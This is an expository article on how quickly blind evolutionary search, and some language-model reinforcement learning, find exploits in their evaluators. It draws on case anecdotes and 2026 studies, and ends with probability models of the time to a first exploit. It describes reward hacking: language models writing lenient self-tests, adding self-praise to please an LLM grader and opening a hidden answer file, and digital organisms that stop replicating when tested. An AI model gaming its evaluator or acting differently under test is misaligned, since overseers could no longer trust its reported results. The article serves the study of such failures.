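# How quickly blind search finds exploits in its evaluator

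## What are blind search and evaluator exploits?

Evolutionary algorithms are search procedures modelled on natural selection. A program makes altered copies of candidate solutions, scores every copy automatically, and keeps the high scorers as parents for the next round. Researchers have used the method to design lenses, repair faulty software and find gaits for legged robots. The method is useful because nobody has to know beforehand what a good solution looks like. But the program keeps whatever scores well, even if it doesn't do what the designer wanted.

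Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, ran into this drawback in 1994 when he evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that drove its joints, and the two evolved together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes his first attempts to evolve walking. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motions but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body starts with potential energy, which a fall turns into speed, and some creatures somersaulted as they landed and so kept moving for longer. Sims then changed the simulation to run without friction or muscle force until each creature's centre of mass had stopped sinking, and began scoring only after that, so height alone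 no longer raised a creature's score.

The falling tower is an *exploit*, a candidate that scores highly without doing what the designer meant the score to measure. The same exploit appeared in *Genetic Robots*, an amateur's account of a project similar to Sims's. The project's first score measured how well a simulated robot crossed a room, and the search produced a tall stick that fell over.

### The evolutionary loop

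Sims's system ran in a cycle that most evolutionary algorithms share. The cycle begins with an *encoding*, the form in which the program stores and alters each candidate. Sims stored each creature as a graph. Each node described a block, its joint and its part of the neural circuitry, and the connections between nodes specified how the blocks attached. A node connected to itself could grow into a chain of identical segments. The encoding determines which creatures are possible and which are one change away from a given parent.

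*Mutation* makes those changes at random. In Sims's graphs, it slightly changed numbers such as a block's dimensions, redirected connections and added nodes. Some offspring also combined pieces of two parents.

The program then grew a body from the graph, placed it in the simulated world, let it move and computed a score, called *fitness*. Scoring one candidate once is an *evaluation*. The *evaluator* is the whole automatic procedure that produces the score, so here it includes the physics simulator as well as the formula for average velocity. In other searches, it may be a suite of software tests or a trained model that grades images.

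*Selection* then decides which candidates reproduce. Sims typically kept a population of 300, let the best fifth survive, and filled the 240 vacant places with their offspring, with the highest scorers producing the most. One round of variation and selection over the whole population is a *generation*. His runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, so a long run took roughly 30,000 evaluations. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), the page that accompanies his video of the results, plainly summarizes the cycle and mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

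Some searches have no generations in this sense. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved small machine-learning programs by replacing one candidate at a time. Each cycle deleted the oldest program, drew a small random sample of the rest, and added a mutated copy of the best program in that sample. Evaluations can be counted in both designs, so they are a better unit than generations for comparing how long searches take.

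### What makes the search blind

The mutation step receives no information from the evaluator. A mutation that lengthens a block is equally likely whether it would make the creature faster or slower. Selection, however, depends entirely on the score, so a blind search can steadily reach higher scores even though its mutations are not directed towards them.

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave this idea its usual name, "blind variation and selective retention", in a 1960 article on creative thought. The word "blind" has caused confusion ever since. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required variations to be random, and concedes that he himself had wrongly equated blindness with randomness. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, returns to the biological meaning, in which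 variation is undirected if a variant's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would be advantageous. She takes a formal version from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that form A mutates into form a, *v* the probability of the reverse change, and *w* the fitness of each form. Mutation is directed if *u* > *v* and the reason is that *w*(a) > *w*(A).

Mutation can heavily favour some changes and still be blind, as long as the preference has nothing to do with their usefulness. Sims's program made small adjustments to a number more likely than drastic ones, but it was still blind because he set those odds without regard to which adjustments would make a particular creature faster.

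Campbell later defined blindness more loosely, calling a trial blind if nobody knows in advance that it will prove worthwhile. By that definition, almost any attempt at a hard problem is blind, even an expert's guess. Kronfeldner prefers the stricter definition, under which variation is directed to some degree if the factors that select variants have any influence on the factors that generate them. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing search methods because it distinguishes a random edit from an expert's guess, even when both may fail.

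Simonton proposes measuring the "sightedness" of a variation as *s* = *puv*, where *p* is the initial probability of generating it, *u* is its eventual usefulness and *v* is the prior knowledge of that usefulness, each between 0 and 1. (His *u* and *v* are unrelated to Sober's.) A random mutation has *v* = 0, so its sightedness is zero however useful it turns out to be. Simonton designed the measure for ideas in a person's head, and it applies only loosely to software, but it places blind and informed variation on one scale.

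### From random sampling to trained models

Random sampling is at the blind end of that scale because it generates each candidate without using earlier ones. Real and colleagues measured how much it helps to build on earlier candidates. They generated random programs for a simple task, fitting data that follow a linear rule, and found that about one in 10 million did better than a standard hand-designed method. With the same total number of evaluations, mutation and selection succeeded five times as often, even though the researchers counted at most one success per evolutionary run. The gap widened on harder tasks, and on nonlinear data only evolution found a solution.

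Real and colleagues attribute the difference to *stepping stones*, intermediate candidates that are a small change away from a better one. Selection can keep a partial solution and build on it, whereas random sampling has to find a complete one in a single draw. They measured the discovery of working programs, not exploits, but selection depends only on the score, so it works the same way for both. The falling creatures probably had easy stepping stones. A slightly taller tower of blocks reaches a slightly higher speed as it falls, so each small increase in height would have raised the score.

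*Informed variation*, further along the scale, uses a gradient (a calculation of which small adjustments would raise the score), prior knowledge or a trained model to guide the changes themselves. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) mutated programs with a diff model, an existing type of language model trained on human programmers' edits to their code. A simple test compared this model with random mutation on a short function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. The function contained up to five planted bugs, and each method had to repair them all in a single edit. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it produced no correct program in 100,000 trials. The model could still repair all five because it had learned to make several related changes together, which random edits almost never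 do.

Such a model also tends to return to the same program structures. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variety came from swapping details such as "left" for "right" within a fixed template. A classical operator, which replaces a random piece of the program with random code, showed no comparable convergence. A trained model thus reaches some distant candidates easily and seldom reaches others. Informed variation could make an exploit easier or harder to find, depending on whether the exploit resembles the code that the model tends to write.

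### Where exploits come from

Some exploits arise because the score leaves out part of the goal. Sims wanted creatures to propel themselves, but his score required only that they move fast. His falling creatures met that requirement while obeying the simulated physics.

Real and colleagues describe a subtler example. In one experiment, they tried to evolve a program that could learn from examples, using data generated by a hidden "teacher" network. When they scored candidates on a single task, the search found the teacher's exact formula, with the teacher's weights written in as constants. That program gave the right answers but could not learn. Real and colleagues do not call it an exploit, but it fits the definition if the goal is a learning algorithm. When they used up to 100 tasks, each with different weights, fixed constants no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learns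 its weights by backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks.

Other exploits depend on a fault in the simulator or the test code. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims also met two of these. His simulator at first computed motion by the Euler method, which advances the world in short time steps and treats rates of change as constant within each step. The resulting errors stay small for ordinary movement but accumulate for fast movement. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. In the jumping experiments, a bug in the collision code threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way.

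The two sources need different repairs. Rewording "swim fast" would not have stopped the twitching swimmers, because they did swim fast within the simulation, so Sims had to correct the physics. The physics was sound for the falling creatures, so he had to change what counted as walking. After he patched the faults, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

A surprising result is not necessarily an exploit. While testing a distributed computing platform, Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a circuit that forwards one selected input signal. The search returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work, so the experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring. They ran the solution on every possible case, and it passed them all. It used the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules to do part of the computation. The solution was odd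 but legitimate, because the rules did exactly what the evaluator was meant to check.

Behaviour that reveals a bug is not always an exploit. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target, unaware that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved arm swung its elbow slowly away from the target, then whipped it back so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until it reached the target. Lehman and colleagues list the case among those that revealed bugs, but it does not meet the definition of an exploit because the arm completed its task.

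### The collection of anecdotes

Most of what we know about exploits in evolutionary search comes from anecdotes like these, and Lehman and colleagues collected the largest share of those used here. Their collection first circulated as a preprint in 2018 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" selection of 32, which covers the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors of the chosen submissions became co-authors. The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four groups: misspecified scores, bugs that evolution exposed, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and parallels with biology. The exploits come mainly from the first two groups.

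The stories needed collecting because researchers seldom publish them. An exploit usually looks like an obstacle to the experiment, so the researcher fixes the score or the simulator and reports only the final, successful run. First-hand accounts recover much of this lost material, but they cannot be used to estimate how often exploits occur, because people volunteered the cases they found memorable, the organisers picked the best of those, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues judge that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but that judgment is based on experience rather than a count. Few of the anecdotes include how long the exploit took to appear.

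The *time to first exploit* is the number of evaluations or generations before a search first produces an exploit. Five features of a search could plausibly shorten or lengthen it. The first is evaluator coverage, the share of possible ways of failing the task that the evaluator would detect and penalise. The second is the expressiveness of the encoding, the range of candidates and side effects it allows. For example, if an encoding doesn't allow tall creatures, the search can't find ones that gain speed by toppling over. The third is the population's size and variety, meaning how many candidates the search holds at once and how much they differ. The fourth is any reward for novelty, which favours candidates that behave unlike earlier ones, as in the method called novelty search. A related method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best scorer of each behavioural type. The fifth is the blindness of the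 variation, the degree to which new candidates arise without information about which changes will raise the score.

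## How often do published cases say how long an exploit took?

Published cases almost never include how long an exploit took. The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected on misspecified scores and exposed bugs cover 18 cases, counting each experiment separately. Only four of the accounts mention time at all, and none gives a number of generations or evaluations.

| Case | What the search produced | Timing given |
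|---|---|---|
| Sims, walking | Tall creatures that fall over | None |
| Krcah, jumping | Motionless towers, then poles that somersault | None |
| GenProg, sorting code | A program that returns an empty list, which counts as sorted | None |
| GenProg, answer files | A program that deletes the files of correct answers | "After several generations" |
| GenProg, processor limit | Programs that sleep forever | None |
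| Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, learning to avoid poison | Networks that alternate eating and refusing, because food and poison alternated | None |
| Ofria, effects of mutation | Organisms that stop replicating during a test | "Later" |
| Gagné, lens design | A lens over 20 metres thick | None |
| Punch, carbon structures | All the atoms at a single point | None |
| Schoenauer, underground geology | High-scoring but absurd piles of rock | None |
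| Sims, swimming and jumping | Motion powered by simulator errors | None |
| Cheney, soft robots | Tiny bodies that sink into the ground and bounce out | None |
| Miikkulainen's class, tic-tac-toe | Distant moves that crash the opponent's program | None |
| Feldt, aircraft brake | Forces so large that the calculation overflows | "Almost immediately" |
| NERO, a video game | Robots that wiggle up vertical walls | None |
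| Q*bert, an Atari game | Two ways to collect points without end | None |
| Ecarlat, robot arm | An arm that forces its disabled gripper open | None |
| Moriarty and Miikkulainen, robot arm | An arm that turns by inertia | "Five times as long" |

Each of the four phrases is relative to something the account leaves out. Without the population size, "several generations" could mean dozens or thousands of evaluations. "Almost immediately" is relative to Feldt's expectation that his problem would take many generations. Ofria's "later" means after replication rates had held steady for an unknown length of time. The factor of five is the most exact figure, but it comes from the case of the arm with the disabled motor, which was not an exploit.

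The length of Sims's usual runs gives a rough upper limit on how long his falling creatures took to evolve. If his first attempts were as long as his later runs, the creatures appeared within about 30,000 evaluations, but they could have appeared within the first hundred.

Published cases seem more likely to say how long a search took when it found the intended solution rather than an exploit. For example, Lehman and colleagues report that Adrian Thompson needed 5,000 generations to evolve the circuit he wanted, one that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one.

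The collection describes most experiments in a paragraph or two, so a researcher's own paper or logs may contain counts that it omits. Some of the experiments were set up in a way that could produce such counts. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) ran his system five times at each of 16 settings. Those 80 runs could show how much the time to an exploit varies, but he ran them to obtain controllers that fail on different inputs and can compensate for one another's failures. He does warn that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because every evolved program depends on it.

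A few cases outside the collection do include figures for how long the exploit took. Two examples are the CacheCraft project, which reported an exploit at iteration 1264, and an experiment that evolved images to fool classifiers.

### Why the anecdotes cannot give a rate

Even if every account included a count, the counts would be misleading, because an exploit enters the record only if it appears before the run stops.

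A collection of anecdotes includes only the runs that produced an exploit, which can hide almost all of a tenfold difference in speed. For example, if one search has a 1% chance of producing the exploit in each generation and another has a 0.1% chance, the average waits would be 100 and 1,000 generations if the runs never stopped. But if both searches stop after 100 generations, the runs that produce the exploit take 42 generations on average in the first search and 50 in the second. The difference is still visible in the share of runs that produce the exploit, which is 63% for the first search and 10% for the second, but the anecdotes don't include that share.

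A run that ends before any exploit appears is a *censored run*. It shows only that the first exploit would take longer than the run lasted. The collection leaves such runs out. Fast exploits may also make better stories than slow ones, which would bias the sample further.

Repairs cause a different problem, because each one creates a new evaluator, and the time taken to exploit it has to be counted separately. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. To fix this, he scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked their foot off the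 ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to remove any mutation that made an organism replicate faster. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognise it and stop replicating there. After Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms sometimes performed the tasks that speed up replication and sometimes didn't, so a mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally stopped them by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. The published account says only that the first exploit came "later", and gives no timing for the second.

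His case also shows how uncertain the date of an exploit can be. Ofria noticed that replication rates were rising, and worked out the cause after a period of confusion. The first organism that halted during the test must have lived some time before that. Anecdotes usually date an exploit, if at all, by when someone saw something strange, so an exploit that nobody notices goes undated. An exploit could also be dated by when the search first produces an exploiting candidate, or by when that candidate's descendants take over the population. These three moments may be close together in a short run but far apart in a long unattended one.

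### What the Q*bert scores show

The original paper on the Q*bert exploit adds a lot of detail, but it may still not tell us much about how long the exploit took. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s, to train neural networks to play eight Atari games, including Q*bert. The player in Q*bert hops between platforms and avoids enemies.

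The search kept one central network with about 1.7 million weights. In each iteration it made 798 copies, added random noise to the weights of every copy, and played one game with each. It then ranked the copies by score and moved the central network towards a weighted average of the best 50. The variation was blind because the search added noise without regard to which changes would help.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three separate runs per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors. They call the end of training "5 hours" because twice as many processors would have needed half the time. They also saved the central network at "1 hour", which was after two real hours or one billion game frames, whichever came first. They tested both versions in 30 games with slightly different starts and reported the mean score and its standard deviation.

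| Q*bert runs, ordered by score | "1 hour" | "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Lowest | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

They ordered the runs separately at each mark, so a row does not necessarily follow one run through time.

The enormous score comes from a bug. After completing the first level, the network hops about, apparently at random. The game does not advance to the second level, the platforms blink, and the player gains close to a million points before the time limit. The network found the bug in 8 of its 30 test games and scored low in the other 22, so its average is the roughly 263,000 in the table.

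The search also found a second exploit, in which the player jumps off the platforms to lure an enemy to its death and repeats this indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points for a new one, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the player's death. Neither group says when the search found the exploit.

At "1 hour", each of the three networks earned exactly the same score in all 30 games, so none of them showed the bug. At "5 hours", one did. The central network in that run therefore became able to trigger the bug between the two marks, a span of about eight real hours. The number of evaluations in that span is harder to estimate, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not give the iteration at either mark. They say that a run had time for thousands of iterations at most, and every thousand iterations involve about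 800,000 games.

The frequency is even less certain than the date. The bug appeared in one of three runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 91% for the share of ten-hour runs that would find it. The other two runs ended at ten hours, and we don't know whether they would have found it later. Q*bert was also one of eight games in the study and became famous because of the bug, so the one-in-three figure is a selected result.

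The search could also have triggered the bug long before the first mark. The checkpoint scores belong to the central network, whereas the search tries out changes in the 798 noisy copies. A copy may have triggered the bug in its only game and scored a million points, yet moved the central network only slightly towards its own parameters. The weights in the average depend only on rank, and by the paper's formula the best copy receives about 8% of the total, whether it wins by ten points or by a million.

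The training curves are unlikely to show how long the exploit took to find, because they rest on only two test games per iteration. Even the final network, which triggered the bug in eight games out of 30, would fail to trigger it in either game about 54% of the time. A version that triggered it in one game out of 50 would have a 55% chance of never triggering it in all 30 checkpoint games.

### Studies that record onset

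Three studies from 2026 measure when exploits appear, but none of them involves blind search. Two train language models by reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the third tests trained models in games. Researchers studying mutation and selection can reuse these studies' methods for defining and recording when an exploit begins, but not their numbers.

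In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) logged 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems. They deliberately left a loophole in the evaluator. In one version, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but didn't show its code, so the model could write its own lenient test and pass. An automatic check labelled every attempt as correct, an exploit or something else. The *onset* is the first training step when at least half the attempts are exploits.

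Repeated runs with identical settings reached that point at quite different times. Deng and colleagues split ten runs of each setting into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The prediction was off by 24% on average across eight settings, and by 45% in the worst one. A simulator they had fitted to runs of a smaller model had an average error of 11%. If five runs give such a rough estimate, a single run gives very little information about how quickly its setting produces exploits.

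This kind of onset marks when an exploit takes over, which may be long after it first occurs. Some of the models already used the loophole occasionally before training began, and a higher starting rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. The takeover date shows when the exploit ruins the run, but measuring how quickly a search finds an exploit requires the date of its first occurrence.

When a run never reached the halfway point, Deng and colleagues recorded its last step as the onset. This keeps censored runs in the data, but it treats "later than step 400" as "at step 400" and can make exploits look faster than they are. It can also make predictions look more accurate than they are. In the setting with the lowest learning rate, both the simulator and the five real runs predicted the median with an error of exactly zero, probably because the final step was recorded as the onset for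 all or most of the runs.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which another language model grades the answers. They gave a bonus to answers with one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and kept a second score without the bonus. They define the onset of reward hacking as the point when the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest results as an interval.

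The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Most of the intervals are narrow, but the one for a required layout runs from step 301 to step 443, so the definition of onset alone can shift it by 142 steps. In two of the eight settings, no exploit had taken hold by the end of training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare there for the model to find it in time. In the other six settings, the onset came sooner if the feature had often accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, which fits this explanation. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

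Wang and colleagues then tested how well the onset of an exploit can be identified afterwards. They gave AI agents the training logs without the bonus-free score and asked at which step the exploit began. The best agent's errors totaled 120 steps over six runs. A less successful agent put the start of self-praise in medical answers at step 158, when the reference onset was 460, and another put the start of the layout feature at step 121 instead of 301. Apart from the missing score, the agents had complete logs, which is much more information than a researcher has when recalling an experiment years later.

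*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting a time to first exploit. The researchers planted an exploit in a mock file system that language models could access while playing text games. For the word game Wordle, the exploit was a hidden file with the answer. The program that ran the game flagged any attempt to open the file, so it detected the first exploit when it happened.

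Each model played 20 series of ten games and remembered the earlier games in a series. Roth and colleagues plotted the share of series with at least one exploit by each game. This curve handles censoring well because the gap between it and 100% shows the series still without an exploit. Models often played several games before they first opened the file, and after that they almost always opened it again. Two of the five models never opened it in this setup. Roth and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that a model may open a file out of curiosity, with no intention to cheat. The method also times only exploits that somebody thought to plant, whereas most of those in the anecdotes surprised their designers.

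### Evaluations, generations or tokens

The reported waiting time also depends on whether it is counted in generations or evaluations. Ten generations, or rounds of variation and selection, would take 2,400 evaluations in Sims's search, 7,980 in the Q*bert search and 10 in *AutoML-Zero*. Generations are worth reporting alongside evaluations because they show how many times selection could build on an earlier partial exploit.

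Counting evaluations has its own drawback, since some take much more computation than others. One Q*bert game may end after a few moves and another may last for 25,000 steps. The difference is larger still when a language model proposes the changes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that such searches should be measured in tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes. They examined logs of 600 runs covering five tasks and three search methods. One proposed program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task. A program that the model wrote from the task description alone used 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt didn't need to include earlier programs.

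Comparing equal numbers of programs thus gave evolution about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. When both used the same number of tokens and exploits were removed, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Counting model calls instead of programs hardly helps, because the number of tokens per call varies almost as much as the number per program.

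The same argument applies to exploits. A method that finds one after 50 proposals of 30,000 tokens each has used more tokens than a method that needs 200 proposals of 5,000 tokens each. But token counts can't be used to compare blind search with informed search, because a random mutation uses no tokens. A report can compare those two by number of evaluations and add the total compute used.

Oved and colleagues also describe an exploit without saying how many proposals or tokens the search took to find it. They say only that the search found it "early and cheaply". The task was to schedule 300 database transactions, and the best program scheduled only three of them but scored five times the baseline. They report that the exploit affected three of 120 runs, which gives an estimated rate of 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 7%. When a different model proposed the changes,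 none of the 118 winning programs they checked had the fault, but that difference could easily be chance.

### What a report should contain

A report should first list every run. Researchers usually repeat a search with different *seeds*, the starting values for its random numbers, and the list should give each run's seed, its length and whether an exploit appeared. Suppose a researcher does ten runs of up to 30,000 evaluations, stopping a run early if it produces an exploit. Two runs produce one, after 12,000 and 21,000 evaluations, and the other eight finish without one. The average wait in the two successful runs is 16,500 evaluations. All ten runs together contain 273,000 evaluations and two exploits, or one exploit per 136,500 evaluations, if the chance stays the same throughout a run. Leaving out the eight censored runs therefore makes the search look about eight times faster at finding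 exploits than it is.

For each run with an exploit, the report should give the population size and the number of evaluations and generations before the exploit first appeared. It should separately give the date somebody detected the exploit and explain how they did so. If the researcher then repairs the evaluator, the next run starts a new series, counted from zero.

If a search stored its candidates, an exploit can be dated accurately even if nobody noticed it at the time. Oved and colleagues went through each search's candidates in order and re-ran a program under a stricter check only if its score would beat the best valid program so far. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. The first program to fail the check shows when an exploit first took the lead, but the method misses any earlier exploit that scored too low to be re-run. They recommend that future searches also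 store the share of the task each candidate actually completed.

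## What does theory say about the time to a first exploit?

Because there are so few recorded counts, we can estimate how long an exploit should take under simple assumptions. The simplest search draws each candidate independently. If each draw has the same probability *p* of being an exploit, the chance that *n* draws all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The first exploit takes 1/*p* evaluations on average.

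Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit, so *p* = 0.00001, and the search scores 500 candidates per generation. The average wait is 100,000 evaluations, or 200 generations. The search has to run for about 300,000 evaluations, or 600 generations, to have a 95% chance of finding an exploit.

Single runs vary widely around that average. Half of them produce the exploit within 139 generations and one in 20 within about ten, while one in 20 still has none after 600. Earlier failures don't change the chance of success in later generations, so after 200 generations without an exploit, the average remaining wait is still 200 generations.

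The same formula shows that a censored run proves little. If *n* evaluations produce no exploit, then *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Sims's longest run had 30,000 evaluations. A run of that length with no exploit rules out, at the same confidence, exploits more common than one in 10,000 evaluations, but it would miss a one-in-100,000 exploit 74% of the time.

### Exploits and solutions as competing targets

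The search may find an intended solution before it finds an exploit. If each draw has probability *p*ₑ of being an exploit and *p*ₛ of being an intended solution, the exploit comes first with probability *p*ₑ/(*p*ₑ + *p*ₛ), because draws that are neither don't affect the order. For example, if one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit and one in a million is an intended solution, the search finds an exploit first about 91% of the time.

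Here *p*ₑ is the total for all exploits. Ten exploits, each as rare as the solution, would give the same 91%, and fixing one of them would lower it only to 90%.

Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the intended outcome. In these terms, they are claiming that *p*ₑ is often larger than *p*ₛ, though they measure neither. Simple candidates are not necessarily common, but there is some reason to expect them to be. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, a study of the branching computer figures that Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution, cites evidence of a "simplicity bias" in models of RNA folding, protein complexes and the yeast cell cycle, where far more genotypes tend to produce a simple outcome than a complex one. If the encodings used in evolutionary computing behave similarly, random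 mutation will find simple exploits early because many genotypes produce them. For instance, a tower that only has to be tall enough to topple is simpler than a creature that has to coordinate its limbs to walk.

The formula does not include scores, so a solution's score does not affect how soon search finds it. Schaper and Louis (2014) showed this with simulated RNA in *The arrival of the frequent*. They started 1,000 molecules, each 12 letters long, on one folded shape and made two other shapes fitter. From the starting shape, 6.7% of single mutations led to one of these shapes and 0.15% to the other, so the formula gives the more common shape a 98% chance of arising first. In the simulations, the more common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rarer one was much fitter.

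Schaper and Louis also found that waiting times can differ widely within one system. For RNA of 20 letters, the most frequent shapes appeared after a median of about 1,000 generations, but more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could reach had still not appeared after two billion. The wait was roughly proportional to 1/*p*, although waits for shapes with similar probabilities could differ about tenfold.

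The relevant *p* was the share of mutations from the current shape that led to the new one. Some shapes were common among all possible sequences but could not be reached in one mutation from the population's current sequences. Likewise, an exploit may be common in the whole search space but far from all of the search's current candidates.

### Rewarded and unrewarded steps

Many exploits need several changes, and the time to find one depends on whether the score rises with each change or only after all of them are present. Suppose an exploit needs *k* changes in a fixed order, each with probability *q* per evaluation. If every change raises the score, selection keeps each one, and the whole sequence takes about *k*/*q* evaluations. If the score stays flat until all the changes are present, and one mutation has to make them all, the search takes about 1/*q*ᵏ evaluations.

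With *k* = 3 and *q* = 0.001, the rewarded route takes about 3,000 evaluations and the unrewarded one takes a billion. At 500 candidates per generation, that is about six generations versus two million. Both figures are extremes. The unrewarded route can be faster, because an unrewarded change can persist by luck until the next one arrives. The 3,000 figure assumes that every new candidate descends from one that already has the latest change, which is too optimistic for a large population.

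Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested this kind of calculation in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1993). They scored 64-bit strings by how many of eight blocks consisted entirely of ones. A simple search flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result unless the score fell. By their calculation, the search should complete one of the eight blocks after 301 evaluations. Each later block takes longer than the one before because more mutations fall in blocks that are already complete. The predicted total for all eight was 6,549 evaluations, and the average over 200 runs was 6,179. If the score had rewarded only the complete string, the same calculation would give more than 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) evaluations.

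The sum predicts the simple search well, but a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of strings and recombines them, took about ten times as long on the same problem, needing 61,334 evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to "hitchhiking". When a string completed a block, its copies spread so fast that the wrong bits elsewhere in it spread too, and the population lost the variety it needed to complete the other blocks.

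This gives a way to guess which exploits will come early. The steps toward Sims's towers were probably rewarded, because every bit of extra height raised the score. With the deleted answer files, a program that opened the wrong file or failed to delete the right one would have gained nothing. An exploit like that appears early only if it takes very few changes to reach.

### The Avida experiment

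*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the clearest experiment on rewarded steps. It used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The target was a logic function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The programs' only built-in logic operation was NAND, and computing EQU takes at least five NANDs. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

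Each population began with 3,600 identical programs, each 50 instructions long, that could copy themselves but perform no logic functions. In the main experiment, Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine logic functions. Performing a function made a program run faster, by a factor of 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none.

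The second group failed even though its populations tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million in the first group. They tested more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. The rewarded populations in the first group produced roughly one success per 27 million genotypes tested. The second group tested more than a billion genotypes without a success, so its average rate was below about one in 360 million, with 95% confidence.

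Lenski and colleagues also tried 36 versions in which they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, with ten populations for each version. EQU evolved at least once in every version, so no single one of these rewards was essential. Overall, it evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when they rewarded every function, and the difference could be chance. If exploits behave the same way, a repair that removes one partial exploit may do little to delay the full one.

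Every run lasted 100,000 "updates", or about 15,900 generations at the original program's pace. Lenski and colleagues give the time of EQU's first appearance for only one of the 23 populations that evolved it: update 27,450, or about 4,400 generations. For all 23, they count the steps in the line of descent at which a program differed from its parent. There were between 51 and 721 such steps, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough. The other 27 populations in the main experiment had not evolved EQU when their runs ended, so their times are censored.

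EQU was the intended solution, but an exploit with as many parts should depend just as heavily on rewards for some of them.

### From first occurrence to detection

The waiting times so far end when an exploit first occurs. The exploit then has to survive into the next generation and spread through the population, and a person has to notice it.

A new exploit can be lost by chance even if it has the highest score in the population. In *tournament selection*, the program picks *s* candidates at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full. A new exploit enters *s* tournaments on average, but the probability that it enters none is about e⁻ˢ, which is 14% for tournaments of two and less than 1% for tournaments of five. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies this kind of random loss,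 which biologists call genetic drift.

With tournaments of two, an exploit can also be lost by chance while it still has few copies, which raises the total risk of loss to about 20%. The average wait for an exploit that lasts is therefore about 250 generations in the earlier example, instead of 200. Mutation can lengthen the wait further by breaking the copies. Sims's creatures did not face the risk from random tournaments, because the best fifth always survived.

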